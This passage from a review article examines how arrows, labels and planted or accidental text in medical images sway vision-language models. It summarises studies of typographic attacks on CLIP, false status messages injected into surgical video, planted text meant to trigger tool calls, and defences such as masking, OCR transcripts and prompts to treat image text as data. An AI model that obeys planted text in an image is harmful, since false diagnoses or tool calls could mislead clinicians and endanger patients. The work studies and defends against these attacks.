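The two checks often give conflicting results. The MedGemma and Qwen3.5 models both cited the marks in about 41% of their answers. Without the marks, MedGemma's average accuracy rose by 0.2 points, while Qwen3.5's fell by 1.8. The GPT models cited the marks in only 19% of their answers, but GPT-5.4-mini still had one of the largest drops in accuracy.

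A model can mention a helpful label and still get the answer wrong. One question was about a 14-year-old girl with a twisted left fallopian tube, which was labeled on the image. The model cited the labels for the left ovary and left fallopian tube but wrongly answered that both were twisted.

A model's explanation is weak evidence of what it based its answer on, because models can describe images they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time.

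The last column of the table combines the two checks. It resembles a flip rate, but the denominator includes every answer that cited the mark, even wrong ones. It probably overstates how much models depended on the marks, because some answers would have changed between runs anyway. For the Qwen3.5 models, 5.6% of all comparisons met the definition of harmful reliance, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. At least 3.8% of the comparisons must therefore have changed from wrong with the mark to right without it.

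Removing a mark can also understate its influence. If a model used an arrow but could have found the tumour without it, its answer would stay the same. The test shows whether the model needed the arrow for that answer, which matters more than whether it used the arrow when judging if the arrow inflated its score.

### Arrows that belong to the question

Some questions need their arrows to make sense. Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study*, added a red arrow to 16 urology images and asked chatbots to identify the finding it pointed to. An image may show several organs and more than one abnormality, so without the arrow the model would have to guess which finding the question was about.

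The study tested GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Microsoft Copilot in May 2025 and found no clear improvement with the arrows. It used so few images that it could easily have missed a useful effect. The researchers also changed the question when they added the arrow, from a general description to the specific finding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the arrow's effect.

Even a legitimate marker can change which skill a question measures. *Your other Left!* (2025) tested whether models could identify the relative positions of organs. Adding markers to the images helped only slightly when the questions still named the organs, but GPT-4o and Pixtral, an open model, did much better when the questions referred only to the markers. The models no longer had to recognise the organs to answer, so the higher scores are weak evidence that they know anatomy.

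Whether an arrow or circle inflates a model's score depends on how the model will be used. A benchmark with circled nodules is a reasonable test if a radiologist will circle a nodule and ask the model what it is. But if the model is supposed to find nodules by itself, the circles give it part of the answer by showing where the nodules are.

### High scores without any image

Arrows explain only a small part of how models can do well without reading the scan. Wang and colleagues also tested 13 open models or model settings on all 7,706 questions with parts of the input removed:

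| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Guessing would score about 22%. Removing the images lowered accuracy by less than nine points, so the models could get most of their score from the text. In the experiment with 306 questions, lengthening the wrong options lowered average accuracy by 6.6 points, far more than removing arrows did in the image test.

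Models from the large companies have shown similar results. On a Japanese radiology board exam where every question included images, OpenAI's o3 scored 72% with the images and 67% without them, according to *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*.

Some of this is legitimate, because doctors also use a patient's age, symptoms and history, which can make one diagnosis much more likely than the others. A high score without images also doesn't show that a model ignores images when it has them, as *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) notes about such tests in general. But when a model scores high without images, its score with images is poor evidence of how well it reads scans.

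Researchers can remove the questions that models answer correctly without images, but scores on the remaining questions can still be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues took a similar approach to assemble a set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM. Accuracy was 26.6% with the full input and 5.2% without images. Guessing would give at least 20%, so the selection probably favoured questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer. Medical experts reviewed 70 errors and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the questions or data, so a low score can reflect faulty questions as well as a model's poor reading of the images.

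### What to ask about a vendor's score

A hospital should ask the vendor how the same model scores on the same questions without the images, and what score to expect from guessing. For example, in tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% on MedXpertQA-MM, one of the six audited benchmarks. Without the images, it answered 877 of the 2,000 questions correctly, or 43.9%, while guessing among five options would give 20%. The images therefore added 21.6 points, which is a better indication of how the model uses images than the 65.5% alone.

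The vendor should also explain how it ran the test without images and count refusals separately. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the researchers left the image out without saying so. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-4o scored 3.4% on 175 *NEJM* questions without their images because it often refused to answer. Refusing is sensible when the image is missing, but it makes the score useless for measuring how much the text reveals about the answers.

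The hospital needs to know how many test images had arrows, circles or readable labels, and how removing the ones the task doesn't require changes the model's score. A separate score for images that never had markings is easier to produce but less informative, because those images may show easier or harder cases than the marked ones. The vendor should state who or what identified the markings and whether clinicians checked the edits.

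Finally, the hospital should ask whether the model could have seen the benchmark in training. *A Controlled Audit of Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) notes that the images and answers of common medical benchmarks have been freely downloadable for three to seven years. A model that has memorised an answer can get the question right with or without the arrow, so removing the arrow wouldn't reveal the memorisation. Testing the model on private images would reduce this risk, provided they resemble the ones the hospital will send it, including any markings its staff normally add.

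## What happens inside a model when words and picture conflict

The experiments on slides, scans and skin photos compared models' inputs with their outputs. Other researchers have studied the steps in between, mostly with everyday photographs and open models, since the companies behind the largest models don't publish their parameters. Written words can affect the answer at two points. The image encoder may represent a written word much like the thing it names, and the language model may then rely on the word more than on the rest of the picture.

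### CLIP's response to written words

The term "typographic attack" comes from early work on CLIP, OpenAI's contrastive encoder. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes single neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept in different forms. One responded to both pictures of Spider-Man and the word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and dollar signs, and OpenAI reported that it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron. The Decoder describes an example in which CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod.

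CLIP classifies an image by choosing the label whose encoding is most similar to the picture's. The captions in its training data often repeat words that are visible in the picture, such as a brand name, so reading those words presumably helped it match captions to pictures. As a result, the encoding of a photo of an apple with "iPod" written on it can be closer to that of "iPod" than to that of "apple".

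### Which encoders and language models are more susceptible

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. They made a second version of each of the 1,162 photos with the word covered. Each of 99 encoders then had to choose between the object and the written word. On average, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower when the word was visible.

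More training made encoders better at recognising objects but worse at ignoring words. The table compares encoders of the same design trained on different amounts of data from one source, DataComp.

| Encoder | Image-text pairs processed in training | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 128 million | 90% | 91% |
| ViT-B-32 | 13 billion | 99% | 79% |
| ViT-B-16 | 1 billion | 98% | 80% |
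| ViT-B-16 | 13 billion | 99% | 68% |

The most likely explanation is that the encoder with the least training hadn't learned to recognize words. The effect of patch size also suggests that encoders better at recognizing words are more easily misled by them. When trained on the same data, the encoder with 16-pixel patches scored 69% with the word visible and the one with 32-pixel patches scored 75%, perhaps because smaller patches capture letters in more detail.

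The choice of training images also matters. An encoder trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 89% with the word visible. The same design scored 71% when trained on image-caption pairs that an OpenAI CLIP model had selected as good matches. CLIP probably rates pictures containing words from their captions as good matches, so this selection would favour pictures with text. The number of parameters in the encoder made no clear difference.

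Westerhoff and colleagues also tested complete VLMs. The LLaVA models below all use the same image encoder, which appears in the first row on its own.

| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's encoder alone | 99% | 34% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 98% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 99% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99% | 85% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97% | 58% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99% | 52% |
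| Gemma 3, 27B | 97% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99% | 97% |

The encoder alone classified images by the written word about two thirds of the time, but the largest LLaVA model got 85% right with the same encoder, so the encoder's output must still contain plenty of information about the object. Part of the reason may be that LLaVA receives a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image, while the encoder classifies from a single summary of the whole image.

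Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' weakness comes from their encoders, but their follow-up gives this little support. They trained a LLaVA model with an encoder that lost only 25 points when the word was visible, compared with 65 for the usual encoder. The new model lost 44 points and the original lost 42. They tested only one small language model, without tuning, so a better-integrated encoder might still help. Gemma 3 also doesn't fit the explanation well. It uses a SigLIP encoder, and SigLIP encoders of about the same size scored at least 84% by themselves with the word visible, much better than the two smaller Gemma models.

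GPT-4o lost less than three points here, but it got every answer wrong when pathology slides carried a false label. A clock is much easier to recognise than a tumour stage, and T3 is a more plausible label for any bowel tumour than "taxi" is for a clock. Good results on sticky notes are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe with medical images.

### Switching off the attention heads that carry text

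*Dyslexify* traces how a written word reaches CLIP's summary of an image. The encoder keeps this summary in an extra token, alongside the tokens for patches of the image. In every layer, components called attention heads control how much information from each patch goes into the summary.

The team trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the added word from the summary after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, and by the last layer the classifiers could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

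To find the heads responsible, the team took 10,000 photos with little text of their own and added words at a known position. They then did the following:

1. For each head, they calculated the share of its attention to the patches that went to patches with text. If a head gave 0.30 of its attention to text and 0.10 to the rest of the picture, its score for that photo would be 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.
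2. They ranked all heads by this score across the photos.
3. Starting from the top, they switched off one head at a time by setting its contribution to the summary to zero. They left it off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words.
4. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures would have dropped by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

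This switched off 8 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest model and between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads in the others. Accuracy on everyday pictures with misleading words rose by 17 to 22 percentage points.

The ranking shows only that some heads attend to text, but switching them off shows that they help the word change the answer. In a further test, the team left the heads on but reduced the share of attention they gave to the patches, and the misleading words lost influence as that share fell. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model also responded to watermarks and copyright notices already in ordinary photos, so its response is not limited to text added to mislead the model.

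The team repeated the procedure on WhyLesionCLIP, an encoder for skin lesions:

| Image collection | Original accuracy | With a false word | With a false word, heads off | Without a false word, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% | 40.2% |

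Switching off the heads recovered 88% of the lost accuracy on the Melanoma collection, 70% on ISIC2019, 55% on BCN20k and 31% on HAM10k. The ISIC2019 result is probably inflated because the team used that collection to choose the heads. ISIC2019 also includes images from BCN20k and HAM10k, so those two aren't fully independent tests either.

The written word was easier to identify from the summaries of a related X-ray encoder, WhyXrayCLIP, than from those of the skin encoder, although one heading in the paper reverses this comparison. The team suggests that side markers such as "R" in the X-ray training images may have taught the encoder to represent text. This is plausible, but the team didn't train an encoder on X-rays without markers to test it.

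The repair makes the encoder worse at reading, by 8 to 30 points on a word-recognition test. That could be a problem in radiology, where a model may need to read the side marker. The repair also protects only the summary. Many VLMs, including LLaVA, use the patch tokens, which can still carry the text to the language model. Blurring the text before it reached the encoder worked better on everyday pictures, but that doesn't show how the encoder handles words.

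### Where the text enters the language model

In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) traced the text further, into the language models of five open VLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used software to erase the writing from photos with signs, labels or screens. For 315 pairs of photos, they subtracted the model's internal activations for the erased version from those for the original to see what changes inside the model when text is present.

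They then looked for the few directions that accounted for most of these differences. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation at layer 17 of 36. To test whether the model uses these directions, they removed them while it answered questions about other photos:

h′ = h − Σ (h · pᵢ) pᵢ

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and each pᵢ is a direction of length 1. The product h · pᵢ measures how much of h lies along that direction, and the formula subtracts this amount.

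Removing the directions made the models much worse at reading. The layer where this did the most damage depended on the model:

| Model | Most sensitive layer | Drop in reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 (6% of the way through) | 75 points |
| Phi-4 | 8 (25%) | 44 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 18 (50%) | 70 points |

InternVL and Phi-4 receive all the image information at the start of the language model, whereas Qwen3-VL receives it over several early layers. Steinberg and Gal think this is why text becomes usable later in Qwen3-VL.

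Removing part of a model's activations could impair reading simply by damaging the model, so the researchers ran controls. When they erased areas without text and repeated the procedure, reading accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. They also switched off the 93 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that focused most on text. Reading fell by 8.2 points, while object counting improved by 5.0. Switching off 93 random heads lowered reading by only 2.1 points and counting by 6.8.

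This is good evidence that Qwen3-VL-4B needs those directions to read. The evidence that they are specific to reading is much weaker for InternVL, where removing one direction at layer 2 also cut accuracy on spatial questions from 69% to 25%. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the most sensitive layer was layer 18 for signs and labels, layer 30 for a general reading test and layer 4 for infographics, so there may be no single layer where a developer could block all text.

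Steinberg and Gal tested whether the models could still read, not whether they resisted false text. A model that can't read a false diagnosis can't copy it, but it might still be unable to diagnose the image correctly. The study also used no medical images.

### False readouts on surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (July 2026) reports tests run in February 2026 on models from 2024 and 2025. The tests covered 100 short video clips and eight clinical tasks, such as detecting polyps or a sponge left in the abdomen. The researchers added a false status message that looked like the output of another detection system. It appeared in only the first frame, only the last frame, the first half of the clip, or the whole clip.

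| Model | No message | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL-32B | 70% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |

Longer messages reduced accuracy more, but a single frame was enough to affect every model. A typical clip had about 750 frames. Models usually process only a sample of them, so one frame may have been a larger share of their input than of the full clip.

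The team also tested false alarms, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. A message throughout each clip stated the opposite of what the clip showed.

| Model | Bleeding: correct without message | Bleeding: correct with message | No bleeding: correct without message | No bleeding: correct with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 73% | 20% |
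| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 42% | 70% | 3% |

The messages made every model both miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. Qwen reported bleeding in nearly every clip that had none, although it had already made this mistake in 30% of its answers before the team added the message.

### Whether perception itself fails

The surgical team then asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of any fluid before deciding whether there was bleeding. On the ten clips with bleeding, the false message also led to errors in these assessments. For o4-mini-high, correct assessments of flow fell from 73% to 37%, the same as its final answers. The message affected colour assessments less in every model. The team concludes from these results that the text corrupts perception itself and doesn't merely override the final decision.

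The results don't establish this. The language model writes the steps after it has received the whole clip, including the message. If the message has made "no bleeding" the likely answer, the model can write steps that fit it. A wrong description of the flow would then result from the wrong answer, even though it appears first. The description of colour could stay accurate for a similar reason, because tissue inside the abdomen is red anyway and a model can describe red without reporting bleeding.

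Asadi and colleagues show that a model's written description of an image is little evidence that it used the image. They removed the images from a large set of chest X-ray questions and trained a small text-only model on the remaining text. It outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than ten points on average, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model had never processed an X-ray, so its explanations can't have been based on one.

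One of the surgical team's results counts against their conclusion. With the false message on screen, Qwen found the bleeding in 42% of its answers when asked directly and in 67% when asked to work in steps. Qwen's image encoder doesn't receive the question, so its output should have been the same both times. If the text had destroyed the information about bleeding in the encoder, a different prompt couldn't have recovered it. But the prompt's worked examples may have made Qwen more likely to report bleeding whether or not it was there, and the test had no clips without bleeding to check this. Working in steps lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 50% to 37%.

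The studies of everyday photos also suggest that models often retain information about the picture. In CLIP, information about the object kept increasing from layer to layer despite the added word, and the largest LLaVA model could usually name the object even though its encoder alone couldn't. To test this for surgery, researchers could train a simple classifier to detect bleeding from the encoder's output with and without the message. If the classifier did equally well in both cases, the failure would have to occur after the encoder.

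### False text beside the image

If the language model is largely responsible, false text should also mislead the model when someone types it next to an unaltered image. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, using 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had already diagnosed correctly from the image alone. When they added a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the suggested diagnosis 68% of the time. With a false patient history, accuracy was 6.8%. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, but random changes wouldn't favour the suggested disease so strongly. GPT-4V Turbo is now several generations old.

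Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, tested whether models rely more on the text or the image by replacing one of them with the text or image from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Across six open models, on chest X-rays and eye scans, swapping the text hurt performance far more than swapping the image. The team also shows one example where attention to the text changed from word to word of the answer while attention to the image stayed about the same. This is much weaker evidence than the swaps because it is a single case and the team didn't intervene on the attention.

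*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger range of models. The models had to classify 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, using the image and the accompanying clinical text. An answer counted as correct if it matched the original patient's diagnosis, even when the image belonged to someone else.

| Model | Matching image and text | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only |
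|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| MedGemma-4B | 76% | 28% | 72% | 81% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did just as well without the image, and replacing it with one showing the opposite condition hardly affected them. The fall in Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 83% to 17% means that at least 66 of every 83 correct answers became wrong, a flip rate of about 80%. The paper reports a flip rate of 66%, which matches the accuracy figures only if it is a share of all cases. An instruction to put the image before the text made no meaningful difference.

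Some of this preference for text is reasonable. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time with only the image and 83% with only the text. If those errors are independent, the text is right in about 71% of cases where the two sources disagree (0.83 × 0.33 ÷ (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67)). The comparison favours text because software derived the reference diagnoses from the radiologists' reports.

The strongest models followed some kinds of text more than others. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five earlier reports, such as a knee X-ray and a brain MRI, whose findings were the opposite of the current scan's. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, while LLaVA 1.5's fell from 79% to 66%. As with words on everyday photos, text was most harmful when it was directly relevant to the question.

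The surgical study also tested a false statement typed in the prompt, so typed and embedded text can be compared directly. Accuracy with the typed statement was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 21% for both o4-mini-high and Qwen, within five points of the results for the message shown throughout the clip. The wording differed, so small gaps mean little, but false text can do this much harm without being in the image.

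Text in the pixels differs from a typed statement because the image encoder has to read it first. Its effect therefore depends on the encoder's training and patch size, and on how legible the text is after resizing or cropping. A repair inside the encoder can weaken this effect but not the effect of a typed statement. Embedded text can also mislead systems without a language model, such as a CLIP classifier or an image search tool, and it can reach a model without the user typing or noticing it.

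## Detecting, masking or discounting the text

A hospital can't modify a commercial VLM's image encoder the way Dyslexify modifies CLIP's, but it can control what goes into the model and what happens to its answer.

### Keeping text off the pixels

The simplest defence is to store text as DICOM annotations, separate from the picture, and to send the model the stored pixels instead of a screenshot. This may be almost enough for CT. *An extensible big data software architecture managing a research resource*, which describes a Scottish archive of hospital scans, reports no text in the pixels of original CT images.

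It is harder to get X-rays without text. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* explains that the X-ray equipment writes text into the pixels before the image reaches the hospital's archive, so nobody can recover a version without it. Lead letters, pen notes on glass and ink on skin are physically present when the picture is taken, so keeping them out means taking it before anyone adds them.

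### Checking where the file came from

Some optional DICOM fields record a file's history. According to Innolitics's online browser for the standard, one identifies the device that created the file, and another records when a storage system last corrected or converted it. If a workstation created a file that should have come straight from a scanner, software could hold it for review.

This will mostly catch careless changes, because an attacker who can edit the pixels can probably edit the fields too. It also won't catch accidents, such as the hospital's own ultrasound machine printing the wrong label, because the file's history will be in order.

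Software can also remove files that aren't scans. *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories* describes a tool that looks for report pages stored as images, which often contain diagnostic results. It first finds files that may have text in their pixels, then uses their colours to judge whether they show an organ. A model doesn't need these pages to interpret the scan, so they can be removed before it receives the data.

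### What the burned-in annotation field is worth

DICOM's Burned In Annotation field covers only text that could identify the patient, and it can be unreliable even for that. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* reports that the field was "routinely inaccurate". The researchers also tried Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, but didn't trust it to mask text without supervision, so they looked through every image by hand and masked 97.

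The Burned-in Annotation field can also be missing. One small program for reading it, *Extract Burned-in Annotation field*, returns "NA" in that case, and a hospital that treated "NA" as NO would let unchecked images through. It is safer to review images marked YES and to search the pixels whenever the value is NO or missing.

### How much text the tools find

Most tools for detecting and masking text on medical images were developed to protect privacy by removing names, dates and other identifying details. They usually locate the text, read it with OCR, and check whether it identifies the patient.

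In *Open Platform for the De-identification of Burned-in Texts in Medical Images*, Langlois and colleagues tested the first step, detecting the text, on 100 X-ray and ultrasound images with 448 pieces of real text. Their best detector had a recall of 83% (roughly, the share of the text it found) and a precision of 89% (the share of its detections that were text). Making it more sensitive raised recall only to 85% and lowered precision to 72%.

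*Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection* (Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues, 2025) tested complete systems on 1,000 scans with printed text added. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, flagged 66% of the images with identifying text but found only 30% of the individual items. A combination of a specially trained detector, the OCR program EasyOCR and GPT-4o found 98% of the items. The choice of tool also matters for VLMs, because *OsiriXGPT*, a plug-in that sends scans to OpenAI's models for help with reports, uses Presidio to mask text before the images leave the workstation.

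A tool can score high overall on removing patient details and still do poorly at hiding text in images. In 2024 the US National Cancer Institute ran a challenge in which ten teams removed invented patient details from 29,660 files. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports total scores from 97.9% to 99.9%. These scores covered about 581,000 required actions, only 15 of which involved hiding text in an image. Four teams got all 15 right, while three others missed 8, 11 and 12 of them. The team that missed 11 had the highest total score, so even a total of 99.9% is poor evidence that a tool can handle text in images. Fifteen cases are too few, however, to rank the tools on this task.

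### Handwriting, small text and faint text

None of these error rates apply to a pathologist's pen notes, because Truong and colleagues used only printed text and the Langlois test included no pathology slides. Handwriting is probably harder, but a hospital would have to measure the error rate on its own slides.

VLMs now read printed text more accurately than conventional OCR. In *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines*, Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues (2025) report word error rates of 3% for GPT-4o, 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29% for EasyOCR on cropped text from scans. This is a problem for a filter built on conventional OCR, because the diagnostic model may correctly read a word that the filter misreads.

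Even GPT-4o and Gemini had trouble reading text less than 12 pixels high, and could misread the date 20160730 as 28168730. Such errors barely affected the search for identifying details, because a language model can often correct a misspelled name from context. A misread tumour stage would be much harder to correct, since T1 and T3 are both plausible.

The test images included low-contrast text, but the overall rates don't separate it from clear text. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* warns that the date and time on a chest X-ray can also be very hard for people to see and easy to miss in a manual check.

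### Why a privacy tool leaves the diagnosis in place

A privacy tool can work perfectly and still leave a false diagnosis on the image, because the diagnosis doesn't identify anyone. The 2025 benchmark of complete systems classes "Diagnosis: Fibrosis" as text to keep. It does the same for hospital names, although the logos of invented cancer centres changed VLMs' answers on pathology slides. *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) describes a tool that deletes text only if it resembles a sensitive value in the file's data fields, so it would normally leave a planted diagnosis in place.

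Hospitals could adapt these tools, since the first two steps find and read text of every kind. Where a language model decides what to remove, changing the prompt could make it remove diagnoses and keep side markers. But the benchmark's accuracy figures wouldn't apply to this task, because deciding whether a phrase suggests a diagnosis is different from recognising a name or a date.

### What masking removes

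Masking all text avoids that decision but can remove information the model or the doctor needs. *MIMIC-CXR* notes that the text on its X-rays usually gives information necessary for interpretation, such as the image's orientation, the patient's position and the time. The measurements printed on an ultrasound image may be the easiest record of a lesion's size to find. Without the scale bar on a slide image or the ruler beside a mole, a model may have no way to convert pixels into millimetres. The patient's name can also help staff notice that they have opened someone else's scan.

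Selective masking preserves more, but it can miss identifying text or flag text that isn't identifying. In the National Cancer Institute's challenge, one tool removed a patient's last name and left the first. Another misclassified "SEMI-UPRIGHT", which describes the patient's position, as identifying information. Some masks also covered anatomy. Cropping has similar drawbacks and, as happened with the skin agent, can make any remaining text easier for the encoder to read.

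Suppose an X-ray shows a broken left wrist. The pixels contain a lead letter L, the technologist's initials and a printed note that wrongly says "no fracture". Software could handle this invented image in three ways:

| What the software masks | Does the false note reach the model? | Does the L reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| All text | No | No |
| All text except L and R | No | Yes |

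Masking all the text on a wrist image gives the model a fair chance of finding a fracture but makes it hard to tell whether the wrist is the left or the right. The two are close to mirror images, so turning the hand over or flipping the image can make one look like the other.

The hospital could supply the side from the Image Laterality field instead. But if a technologist had selected the wrong side on the machine when imaging a broken left wrist, the field would contain R, and the report would describe a broken right wrist. The lead letter records the side separately, so masking it also removes the chance to catch this error.

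For side markers such as R and L, the best option is for software to compare the letter with the side recorded in the image's metadata and send the case to a person when they disagree. RSNA's *Anonymizing Radiographs Using an Object Detection Deep Learning Algorithm* describes a tool that can keep chosen markers, such as R and L, while removing others. A model could still identify the hospital from the letter's style and use that as a shortcut, so developers might replace the marker with a standard letter in a standard place.

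### Warning the model

If text survives these steps, the remaining option is to make the model discount it. Defensive prompts and supervisor models gave limited protection in the earlier tests on cancer images and brain scans. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of defences on newer models, though not on a medical task. The models had to answer questions about 100 images of documents, each with planted text intended to make the model call a software tool. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the tool the attacker wanted, with the exact inputs the attacker wanted.

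| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt to treat text in the image as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt to use tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy image compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR transcript without suspicious text | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same transcript, with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
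| Full OCR transcript, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

For the last three defences, GPT-5-mini transcribed the text and the main model received the transcript along with the image. Removing suspicious text from the transcript helped only moderately, probably because the same text was still in the image. Providing the full transcript and marking it as untrusted worked best overall, lowering the attacks' average success rate from 60% to 11%.

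No defence worked well for all three models. Halving the resolution almost stopped the attacks on GPT-5.5, but more than half still worked on Gemini. Lowering the resolution could also blur a small fracture in a scan. The results probably overstate how well the defences work, because Chen and colleagues tailored the planted text to the undefended models and didn't adapt it to the defences.

These percentages aren't reliable estimates for hospitals, because getting a model to call a tool with exact inputs is hard, while a single wrong word can change a diagnosis.

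### Reading text without obeying it

Ideally, a model would use text in an image as information without following instructions in it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* that models can partly do this. They gave six models 191 documents, either as text or as images of pages, and planted instructions to change the answer.

The models answered the original questions about as well from the pictures as from the text, scoring between 93% and 102% of their text scores. But they followed planted instructions less often in the pictures. When the instruction was to add a marker to the answer, the share of cases in which the model followed it fell from 94% to 47% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 78% to zero for GPT-5-nano.

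Poor reading doesn't fully explain why the models didn't follow instructions. In a smaller test, the instructions were to add a marker or change the answer's format. GPT-5-nano could copy out about half of them but followed none. Gemini could copy out more than 90%, and it followed 38% of the marker instructions and 58% of the format instructions. When the user gave permission to follow instructions in the document, Gemini followed all of them.

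Despite this protection, Qwen3-VL-8B followed 78% of the in-picture instructions to replace its entire answer. When the researchers tried up to eight versions of an instruction to add a marker or change the format, most of the difference between text and picture instructions disappeared for Qwen and Gemini.

OCR can also make a model more likely to follow instructions in an image. Qwen followed 1% of the instructions to add a marker or change the format when they were in pictures, but 42% when it received an OCR transcript instead. Transcripts gave good results in the tool experiment, but the models there were larger and received the image too, and the attacks were designed for images. A hospital that adds OCR should therefore test the complete system.

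The study also shows why masking has to happen before the image reaches the encoder. When Liu and colleagues blocked the rest of Qwen's language model from using the image tokens at the location of the planted text, the model still followed 47% of the instructions to add a marker, compared with 53% without the block. The encoder had already spread the information to other tokens from the same page. With ordinary text, the same kind of block reduced the rate from 91% to zero.

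None of this helps with a false diagnosis, which is wrong information rather than a command. To discount a note such as "no fracture", the model would have to judge the note's reliability, which these experiments didn't test.

### Warning a person

When software finds text in an image, it can show the words to the doctor beside the model's answer. If the model reports no fracture and the image contains the words "no fracture", the doctor knows the model may have copied its answer. This leaves the side marker and measurements on the image, but someone has to read the warnings.

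Pei and colleagues point out that human review of flagged images corrects false alarms better than it catches missed text, because the reviewer may never receive the images the software missed. One participant in the challenge suggested giving each item a probability and sending uncertain cases to a person as well. That could catch text just below the detector's threshold, but not text that neither the detector nor the reviewer can find.

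## Accidental and deliberate cases compared

A model receives the same pixels whether a pathologist wrote a false note by mistake or an attacker planted it. The table compares the main experiments. "Routine" markings came from ordinary work, "imitated" markings are researchers' copies of these, and "planted" text is text that researchers added while acting as attackers.

| Study and images | Source of the text or marking | Models and dates | Effect | Visible to people? | Remedy tested |
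|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, limb X-rays | Routine: side markers and initials | DenseNet-121 classifiers, 2021 | AUC 0.844 with labels, 0.857 with labels covered | Yes | Covering the labels: small gain |
| Winkler and colleagues, moles | Imitated: surgical ink | Approved skin classifier, 2019 | Moles correctly called benign fell from 90 to 49 of 107 | Yes | Cropping: 104 of 107 correct |
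| Wang and colleagues, exam images | Routine: teaching arrows and circles | 16 models or settings, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, 2026 | Accuracy up to 3.75 points lower without the marks, in published results | Yes | Erasing the marks |
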